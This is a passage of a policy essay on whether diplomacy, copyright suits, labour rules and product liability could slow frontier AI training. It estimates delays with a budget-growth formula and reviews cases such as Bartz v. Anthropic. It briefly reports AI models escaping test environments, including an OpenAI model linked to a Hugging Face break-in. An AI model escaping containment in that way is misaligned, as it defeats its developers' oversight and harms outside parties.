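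None of these commitments would limit training or allow foreign inspections of Chinese data centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which doesn't suggest an offer to slow down. China also endorsed the G20 principles, but so did every other member. Xi loses little by calling for safeguards while China is behind, because any limit that applied first at the frontier would affect American companies first.

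But Washington hasn't publicly offered a mutual limit either, so China has had nothing to refuse. Castro is probably right that China wouldn't stop just because the United States did, but that is little evidence about whether it would stop if the United States offered to stop too. The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk alongside continuing competition, which is consistent with either answer. Talks would risk little in any case, and the former American officials whom Chow interviewed thought Washington would learn something from them about China's progress and weaknesses. The United States could test China's intentions by proposing a limit that would take effect only once both sides had working inspections, and making the proposal would not reduce its lead.

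### The record of past resistance

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most general version of the historical argument in *This time is always different*. Almost all of the many enormous changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some respect. The people who resisted each one had usually welcomed earlier changes and could describe a plausible disaster that made the new one different. They sometimes blocked the change for a time, at least in one region, and on average this went badly for the region. Hanson concludes that anyone who wants to block AI needs concrete reasons to think it is unusually bad compared with these earlier changes.

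Hanson has considered the usual reasons and rejects most of them. He doubts that AIs will merge into a single agent or that their effects are impossible to forecast. He thinks of them as humanity's descendants, made from human writing and inheriting human values, and he would indulge them as people indulge their children, even if they disagree with us and win. He admits that they might kill their ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect". This puts him closer to Castro than to people who expect disaster. His conclusion depends heavily on seeing AIs as descendants, because someone who doesn't has no reason to indulge them the same way.

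Hanson's post doesn't name the regions that suffered. A common example is Ming China, which abandoned its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century and later fell behind European powers that kept sailing. The American bar on human trials of strep A vaccines, which Katja Grace described, also supports his argument. Other cases count against it, such as China's approval of Covid vaccines for emergency use before Western regulators approved any. Those vaccines protected people less well than the best Western ones.

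One reader of the post replied that the record is biased. If opponents usually win when they are right, the worst technologies never arrive, and most of the ones we can study deserved to succeed. This is a serious problem for any average across past technologies, and extinction makes it worse, because no extinct society could record that it should have been more cautious. A long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, but we can't learn much from it about a kind of disaster that could happen only once.

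Another reader pointed out that the evidence comes from regions, whereas many people want a global pause. A region that rejects a technology can lose trade, talent and wars to neighbours that adopt it, and this may account for much of the harm in Hanson's record. If every country paused together, none would fall behind. But they would all still give up the benefits, and they couldn't learn whether the pause was a mistake by watching a country that went ahead. Regional bans often end because people can see what they are missing. So the objection weakens Hanson's estimate of the harm but gives some support to Barnett's fear that a pause would never end. It doesn't help anyone who favours an American ban without an agreement, since that is the kind of regional case Hanson has in mind.

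Hanson has two more objections to a global pause. He says we have never seen a committee block a change until it seemed good and then allow it, and that committees with this power have typically just kept blocking. That is too strong, given how quickly biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA. He also argues that people learn about AI mainly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. This is less persuasive now than in 2023. Under the kind of pause Peter Barnett proposes, researchers could spend years studying existing models, some of which have already escaped from a test environment.

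Even Hanson would change some existing rights. He wants insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, and he would use legal liability to modestly discourage the worst outcomes. Developers could still train whatever they liked, but they would have to pay more often when it caused harm.

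## Would copyright rules slow frontier training?

Authors and publishers are already trying to make developers pay for the copying that training involves. Whether this slows frontier development depends less on who wins than on the remedy the court orders. A rich developer can pay damages and keep training, but it can't easily replace a model that a court orders it to delete.

### Copying, and the defence for it

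The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, describes three stages at which a developer may infringe copyright. The developer first collects and stores the works, then copies them again during training and converts them into numbers, from which the model learns patterns. Finally, the model may repeat a passage when it answers users. A developer can be liable for downloading a pirated book even if training on it was lawful, and a model can produce an infringing passage from a book its developer bought.

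In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). The first and last have mattered most in the AI cases. Developers argue that the purpose of training is "transformative" because a novelist writes to entertain readers, while a developer copies the novel to teach a machine how language works.

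The market factor is harder. Judges agree that a model harms a novelist if people can use it to get free copies of her novel. They disagree about whether to count the licence fee she didn't receive. They also disagree about market dilution, the theory that she is harmed when large numbers of machine-written novels compete with hers, even if they don't copy it. Dilution is the more dangerous theory for developers because filtering out copied passages wouldn't protect them from it.

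The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that courts must weigh all four factors in each case. It also supported the dilution theory. The Justice Department now disagrees, and IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes the department calling one judge's use of the market factor "deeply flawed". Neither agency's position binds the courts.

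### What a winning author can ask for

An author who wins an infringement suit can claim either her actual losses or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Congress did not set these amounts with millions of books in mind, and at that scale they could bankrupt almost any company.

A copyright owner can ask for an injunction against further copying, but American judges don't grant one automatically. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent case that courts also apply to copyright, the owner must show that money would not be enough and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A judge who thinks a model is useful to millions of people might well order payment instead.

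The Copyright Act also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. In its 2023 complaint, the New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its work. Nobody knows whether an American court would treat a model as an infringing copy. Deletion has some precedent outside copyright. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photographs, though Everalbum had agreed to that order in a settlement.

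None of the American copyright rulings below ordered a developer to delete a frontier model or stop a training run. The largest remedy so far is a payment by Anthropic, which also agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept Claude.

### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated their rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". The parties settled before a trial on damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and that some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing.

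ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books. That is about $3,110 per book, or $2,900 after the $101 million the judge awarded the lawyers. The total is roughly four times the legal minimum for that many books, about $360 million, and 2% of the maximum, about $72 billion at $150,000 per work.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. When it agreed to settle in September 2025, it said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year and that it had just raised $13 billion from investors. The settlement cost at most about three and a half months of revenue. By February 2026, Anthropic put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion, so the same payment would have equaled less than six weeks of revenue.

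Alsup's ruling also left developers a cheaper way to get books. He accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans without the authors' permission. At $20 each, 7 million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. If other courts follow him, developers will be penalized for pirating books, but copyright law will barely restrict training.

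### Judges disagree about the market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* for Meta, but he thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful because of market dilution. In his view, the authors suing Meta lost because they hadn't developed evidence of that dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's victory to "poor lawyering" by the other side. In July 2026 he listed the case as awaiting trial on other issues, with no interim appeal of the fair-use ruling.

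Chhabria's comments on dilution were not necessary to his decision, so they don't bind other judges. Sag (2026) objects in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that copyright protects an author's expression, not her market. A different novel written with AI isn't a copy just because it competes for the same readers. I find no easy answer to this objection in the statute's purpose.

 Authors can reply that the machine couldn't have written any of those rival novels without first copying theirs.

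The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, but the case involved a very different kind of AI from frontier models. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos to train the system, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in the memos.

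On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used a rival's material for a very similar purpose in order to compete with it. She added that Ross's system created no new text and only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT differs in both respects, though this is harder to argue when ChatGPT summarises the day's news. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect almost immediate attempts to apply the reasoning to other AI cases.

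Ross shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). So copyright did stop an AI company, but the company was small, and it stopped five years before the appeals court ruled.

### The cases still undecided

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now hearing that case with suits by other newspapers and by authors. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked him to decide central questions before any trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both numbers could be right, since OpenAI counted passages in the model's output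 and the publishers counted articles used as input.

Even at the minimum of $750 per work, statutory damages for 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion. OpenAI could argue for a much lower count, for example by treating each issue of a newspaper as a single work. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and the schedule reported in March included no hearing date.

A victory for the authors in the same litigation might not affect OpenAI's newest models. Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI Advance* reports that Stein removed GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and other newer models from their case and left claims about GPT-3 through GPT-4o Mini. If he ordered OpenAI to destroy those older models, it would lose models it has already surpassed. The authors could sue again over the newer ones, but developers release new frontier models faster than courts decide cases.

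Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users cause any copying in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). At a hearing on 21 October, the judge seemed open to the fair-use defence. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*.

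### Europe's opt-out and Britain's indecision

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, or automated analysis, of works that the user can lawfully access, unless the owner opts out. Owners of material on the public internet must opt out in a machine-readable form. Research organisations may mine works for science even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Kochetkov points out that owners have to rely on that summary because they have no independent way to inspect the data.

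*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that developers who want to sell in Europe must follow European copyright rules wherever they train. It adds that lawyers still dispute whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. If the exception does apply, developers lose access only to works whose owners object, and many of those owners would sell a licence.

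German courts have applied the exception to collecting data but not to models memorising it. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture appeared in a LAION dataset, partly because the website's objection had not been machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It found that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies, which the exception didn't permit. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose how it had used the lyrics and pay damages, though OpenAI could still appeal.

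The High Court in London took the opposite view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in November 2025. It held that the weights of an image generator did not store Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. If American judges adopted the Munich court's view that weights can store copies, authors would find it much easier to ask for a model's destruction, although a developer would probably offer to remove the memorised passages instead.

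Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. Other developers could avoid a strict national rule by training elsewhere. Japan permits commercial training on copyrighted works, and Singapore permits it if the developer has lawful access to the works.

The British government originally favoured an opt-out like Europe's, but creators objected strongly. In its report on copyright and AI, which Parliament had required by March 2026, the government dropped that preference without choosing a replacement.

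### Converting a cost into a delay

Suppose training budgets grow by a factor *g* each year, and a copyright rule permanently takes a fraction *f* of every developer's budget. Developers then have (1 − *f*) of what they would have had, and must wait until growth makes up the difference. The wait is *d* years, where *g* to the power *d* equals 1/(1 − *f*). Taking logarithms gives:

*d* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

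With *g* = 2.5, a 10% loss causes a delay of about six weeks. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold per year, which is close to this growth rate.

| Share of budget lost | Delay if budgets grow 2.5-fold a year | Delay if budgets grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 9 days |
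| 10% | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 8.5 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |

An annual licence bill the size of the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement would take 10% of a developer's $15 billion training budget. If the bill stayed the same while the budget grew 2.5-fold, it would take only 4% the next year, and the delay would shrink to about 16 days. A single payment would matter even less, because the developer would have its full budget back the following year.

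The formula leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let developers recover lost ground faster. At the slowest rate Peter Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If budgets also grow 2.5-fold a year, the six-week delay would shrink to about 19 days. The true delay is probably between 19 days and six weeks, because a smaller budget also pays for fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms.

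The formula also assumes that the rule doesn't change how fast budgets grow. If licence fees made AI less profitable and growth fell from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year, developers would fall about 16 days further behind every year. But a company could pay for licences by raising more money or cutting its advertising, without reducing training. The formula's largest omission is the effect of losing data that no one will sell, which it can't estimate because it only measures money.

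### Who could buy the data, or do without it

The Justice Department shares EFF's concern that smaller developers might not be able to afford licences, and adds that much of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. This is a problem for people who fund copyright suits in the hope of slowing AI, because a licensing rule would most hurt firms that are not building the most dangerous models. Fewer rivals might ease the race somewhat, but would also give the leaders more revenue to spend on training.

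How much a licensing rule would slow those leaders depends on whether they could buy enough data. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Judge Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag thinks licensing can work for a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit, but not for the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a frontier model needs. The Justice Department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible.

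If the Copyright Alliance is right, copyright mainly adds cost, and the table gives a fair idea of the delay. A ban on unlicensed training would be a severe restriction if Sag is right, but the fourth fair-use factor makes such a restriction less likely, because courts generally count lost licence fees only where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. On this argument, copyright owners are most likely to win where developers can most easily buy licences.

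Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, would weaken the rule further. Copyright doesn't protect facts, ideas or general style, so a developer could have an existing model explain chemistry in new words and train the next model on the explanation. It could also train models on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can check, which doesn't require copyrighted books. Synthetic text is a poor substitute for news and other new information, and models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose variety and accuracy. But a developer that already has a strong model needs other people's writing less than one starting from nothing, so the rule would again favour the leaders.

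### The national-security argument

Developers also argue that America would risk falling behind in AI if it enforced these claims. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies had no fair-use access, "the race for AI is effectively over", according to Tech Edition (2025). Google made a similar argument. The Justice Department adopted much of this argument in September 2026, warning that legal obstacles to American AI give an advantage to foreign adversaries that don't face them.

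The argument that copyright rules would help foreign competitors is much stronger if the rules deny developers data than if they only make developers pay for it. A permanent 10% cost would shorten an American lead of roughly eight months by about six weeks, even if Chinese developers paid nothing. That is a real loss, but the United States would still be ahead. Chinese law also requires providers of generative AI to respect intellectual property, though the Justice Department is probably right to doubt that every foreign competitor will face consistent enforcement.

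National security can justify using copyrighted works for training, but it doesn't follow that the use should be free. The government pays for the steel in its warships, and federal law already treats copyright similarly. When a company copies a work for the government and with the government's authorisation, the owner can't stop the copying but can sue the government for compensation. An exemption from copyright would instead make authors bear the cost of a policy meant to protect everyone. In its brief, the Justice Department says it does not contend that the copying in the OpenAI case was authorised under the federal compensation law.

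The national security argument has not yet won a case by itself. Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It later pointed the court to the Justice Department's brief, but still lost. The case was a weak test because it concerned a legal search engine. The argument may carry more weight when a judge must decide whether an injunction against a frontier developer would harm the public interest.

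### What would make copyright a real brake

Copyright would seriously slow frontier training if an appeals court held that training is infringement even when the developer bought the books, and a judge then enforced that ruling with an injunction covering current models and future runs. Market dilution is the likeliest basis for such a ruling, because it doesn't depend on piracy or on a model repeating anyone's words. The injunction would also have to cover works whose owners can't be found or won't license them, because a developer could otherwise pay for licenses and keep training. An order to destroy current models would add to the delay, especially if it also covered the synthetic data they had produced.

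A very large damages award might have a similar effect. If a jury had awarded a quarter of the maximum in the Anthropic case, the company would have owed about $18 billion, more than three times its annual revenue at the time. It might have had to sell itself or stop training for a while. But the threat of such an award also makes companies settle, and a settlement lets them continue training.

A ruling that broad would probably reach the Supreme Court, and Congress could overturn it. The White House has already asked Congress to consider collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates fees on behalf of many copyright owners. This would pay authors and let developers buy the permission that an injunction had denied them.

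## Would labour and consumer rules slow development, or only use?

Labour and consumer law mostly apply to the finished product, unlike copyright, which applies while a developer is building a model. They govern who may use the product, for what work, and who pays when it hurts someone. They could still slow development, but mainly by reducing the money available for it.

### From a rule on use to a smaller training run

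Suppose a state requires a radiologist to check every result when hospitals use AI on medical scans. Some hospitals will buy less AI, so the developer will earn less. Investors may then expect lower profits and invest less, and the next training run may be smaller.

A rule on one industry will usually delay development only slightly, because its effect on the training budget is the product of three fractions. Suppose medical work brings in 10% of a developer's revenue, the rule stops half of it, and the training budget falls by 0.5% for every 1% of revenue lost. The budget then falls by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, the cost-to-delay formula used for copyright gives a delay of about ten days. The three inputs in this example are guesses.

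Lost revenue can also fail to slow development, because investors are paying for what AI may do later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so a bad year for sales wouldn't force it to train less. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. To meet that commitment, it will need a great many customers or more investors, so lost revenue would eventually matter.

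Those commitments could even reverse the effect for a while, because developers can use many of the same chips for training and inference. If a rule drives away customers after a company has agreed to pay for the chips, the company may as well use the spare ones for training.

Companies also use their models internally. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A rule about drivers or therapists doesn't affect a model that writes code for its own successor. If lawsuits made public release too risky, a developer might keep its best models in-house and continue its research there, and outsiders would know less about those models.

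Labour rules would have their largest effect if they changed what investors expect. The $30 trillion market that Anthropic has described to investors is plausible only if AI does much of the work that people are now paid to do. Lasting rules against replacing workers would shrink that market, and might discourage investment years before any developer lost a sale because of them. To have this effect, the rules would have to cover many occupations in many countries, and investors would have to believe that no later government would repeal them.

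### Contracts with writers, actors and dockworkers

The best-known labour rules on AI are in union contracts. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract with the studios limited how AI could be used but did not ban it. AI could not count as a writer, and its output could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could not make writers use AI and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. Actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Neither contract restricted the training of general-purpose models, although the writers reserved the right to argue that training on their scripts was unlawful.

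The contracts protected credit and pay, as union members wanted, but studios kept adopting AI after they took effect. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI company, train a model on its film library. Netflix said in 2025 that it had used generative AI to create a shot of a building collapsing in one of its series, and had finished it about ten times faster than with ordinary effects. Much of this new use was in visual effects, which the writers' contract did not cover.

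Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts won a stricter rule. Their contract, ratified in February 2025 and in force until 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment that works without a human operator. Employers may install partly automated cranes if they also add workers. An earlier contract had already banned full automation, and no port there has a fully automated container terminal. On the Pacific coast, a different union accepted automation in 2008, and operators then automated several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The ban very probably caused some of this difference, although land costs and traffic also differ between the coasts.

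A union that can close the ports can keep a technology out of them for years. The port union had little effect on frontier developers, though, because port cranes don't need frontier models. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) suggests that collective action by workers can also restrict development itself. That is more likely where the employer is also the developer. Unions of the engineers who build frontier AI would have the most bargaining power over it, but most of these engineers have no union.

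### Human drivers, licensed therapists and layoff notices

Other labour rules require a human to be present. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. New York did require a person in self-driving cars, so when Waymo won permission in August 2025 to test up to eight cars in New York City, each needed a specialist behind the wheel. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with nobody in the driver's seat. The rule delayed driverless taxis in New York, but Waymo could develop the technology elsewhere.

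Licensing rules reserve some work for qualified people. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, told people in Illinois that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general-purpose chatbots alone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but someone who can't use a specialised app can still discuss depression with ChatGPT, so the rule may move some users to a frontier developer's product.

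Notice rules don't restrict AI. Federal law generally requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and none ticked it in the first months. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed regular reports to the Labor Department on jobs lost to AI. Such reports might build support for stronger rules, but employers who file them would still be free to replace as many people as before.

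A tax on automation would affect more companies. In 2018, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that bought automated equipment, cutting it by up to two percentage points. People often call this the first robot tax. The country had about 700 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 and about 1,000 in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. There might have been more without the change, but it didn't stop adoption. Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large American companies in 2025. That year, Dario Amodei told Axios that the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. If developers absorbed the whole loss by cutting training in proportion, it would delay them by about 12 days.

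### Product liability in the United States

Consumer law works mainly through lawsuits after someone is hurt. Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends partly on whether software counts as a product, which American courts have often doubted.

The leading case is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), which draws on court dockets, reports that the company mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects, such as a lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output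 is speech.

That ruling only let the case continue, and the parties settled before trial. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) thinks chatbot makers have fewer defences than social media companies did, and says courts have refused to give them the federal protection that websites have from liability for what users post.

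The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define every AI system as a product. An injured person could win a claim by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give an adequate warning or broke an express promise. They could also win without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to escape liability. If the developer had gone bankrupt or was beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system might have to pay instead.

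The bill covers development more than its title suggests. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, training, testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer could therefore be liable for an ability it never meant to create. But defective-design claims and strict liability both depend on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, so they are poorly suited to a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. National Law Review notes that the bill would also apply to harms that happened before it became law, which raises questions of fairness. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

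### Europe's new directive and its missing partner

The European Union already has a law of this kind, a 2024 directive that updates product liability for digital goods. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developers as manufacturers. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

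EU member states must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and the other twelve were further behind. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People in countries that are late may have to rely on the older rules for a while, because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until a country adopts it.

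The directive also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. It compensates only human beings, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to claim for a break-in. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money lost by an AI agent. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could help AI developers, who often don't know what a model can do until long after training it. Countries may remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

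A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament now want it back, while centre-right members say the AI Act is enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new version to cover testing and development as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to harm that AI agents cause before they go on sale. A law with this wider scope would come much closer to regulating frontier development than the directive that takes effect this month.

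| | AI LEAD Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | US bill, not passed | EU law, due in national law on 9 December 2026 | EU proposal, withdrawn in 2025 |
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Not if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous | No | Usually, but courts could presume that it led to what the AI did |
| Harm covered | Injury, property, money, reputation, severe distress | Injury, including recognised psychological harm; property; lost data | Whatever each country's law on carelessness covered |
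| Who could claim | Individuals, groups of individuals, state and federal attorneys general | Injured people | Anyone with a claim under that national law |

### How expected damages change a decision

A developer that expects lawsuits can treat them as a cost, roughly equal to the number of injuries times the chance that each leads to a payment times the average payment. Suppose a companion chatbot has 20 million users and seriously harms one in a million each year. If a quarter of those 20 cases lead to payments averaging $5 million, the company should expect to pay $25 million a year.

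Suppose age checks would prevent half of the injuries. They would save the company $12.5 million a year in damages, so it should add them if they cost less than that. But if the chatbot earns $400 million a year, damages give the company no reason to withdraw it, let alone stop training the underlying model. Liability of this size makes products safer but barely affects the pace of research. It also directs a company's safety work towards the harms that people sue over most, which may not be the most dangerous.

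The threat of damages is least effective at deterring companies from risking a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is only $10 billion. They would still take the risk for a profit of $20 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no lawsuits. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been disasters.

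Character.AI is the nearest thing to an AI company ruined by consumer lawsuits. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). But the company conceded in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Google, which Garcia had also sued, is still building frontier models.

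Research on other abandoned projects suggests that legal trouble matters more once a system is in public use. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 publicly reported cases in which an organisation gave up an AI system, 85% of them after deployment. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about two-fifths. They also surveyed practitioners about 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have abandoned. Many of these had run into trouble before release. Legal concerns came up in only one, compared with technical problems in 14 and shortages of money, skills or computing power in nine.

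The survey was small and hardly any of the projects resembled a frontier model, so the proportions could be quite different at OpenAI or Google. The public cases have the opposite bias, because reporters hear about systems that caused a scandal. Still, the difference is what one would expect if the law mostly affects products that strangers can see and complain about. Chappidi and Singh also found that organisations often abandon a system only temporarily or in one place. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Some organisations stopped building a system because it was cheaper to buy one, including one that had been developing its own language model. Such decisions can send more money to the large developers.

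### Does any rule come near nine months?

By the same formula, a rule that halved every developer's training budget would delay development by about nine months if budgets were growing 2.5-fold a year. In the earlier example, training budgets fell by half a percent for each 1% of revenue lost, so a rule would have to eliminate all of a developer's revenue to halve its budget. Even if training budgets fell in proportion to revenue, the rule would have to eliminate half of that revenue.

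No existing labour or consumer rule comes close to cutting AI training by half. The union contracts govern a few industries, Illinois bans one use in one state, and notice rules don't prohibit anything. Europe's directive covers a large market, but a developer would have to face enormous damages there before it cut its training that much. A tax could have that effect if a legislature set the rate high enough, perhaps at 50% of AI revenue rather than 3%, but such a tax would in effect be a direct restriction.

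Court orders might slow development more than damages would, because their effect doesn't depend on revenue. The AI LEAD Act would let judges grant injunctions, and its definition of design includes training and testing, so a judge could in principle order a developer to change how it trains. Iowa's suit against OpenAI already includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If Iowa won an order forbidding risky tests, frontier work could slow while customers kept using ChatGPT. Such an order is unlikely, since no court has ruled on the count and a judge would probably prefer to require better containment.

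### Who pays for the protection

These rules would harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Requiring a driver in an automated truck reduces the savings from automation, and shoppers will pay part of the difference. Cheap therapy apps are most useful to people who can't afford or find a therapist, and banning the apps doesn't give those people access to one. Requiring human drivers could also lead to more deaths. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found far fewer serious crashes than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. The study deserves some suspicion because Waymo was evaluating its own cars, but a legislature that ignored it would be risking other people's safety.

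The rules can also protect established businesses from competition. A licensing law prevents bad advice from machines, but it also keeps up licence holders' fees. Product liability is easier to handle for a company with lawyers and insurance. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds apps with Anthropic's coding tool, thinks the new directive will matter more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software. A one-person business faces the same kind of claim as OpenAI but, unlike OpenAI, could not survive losing it.

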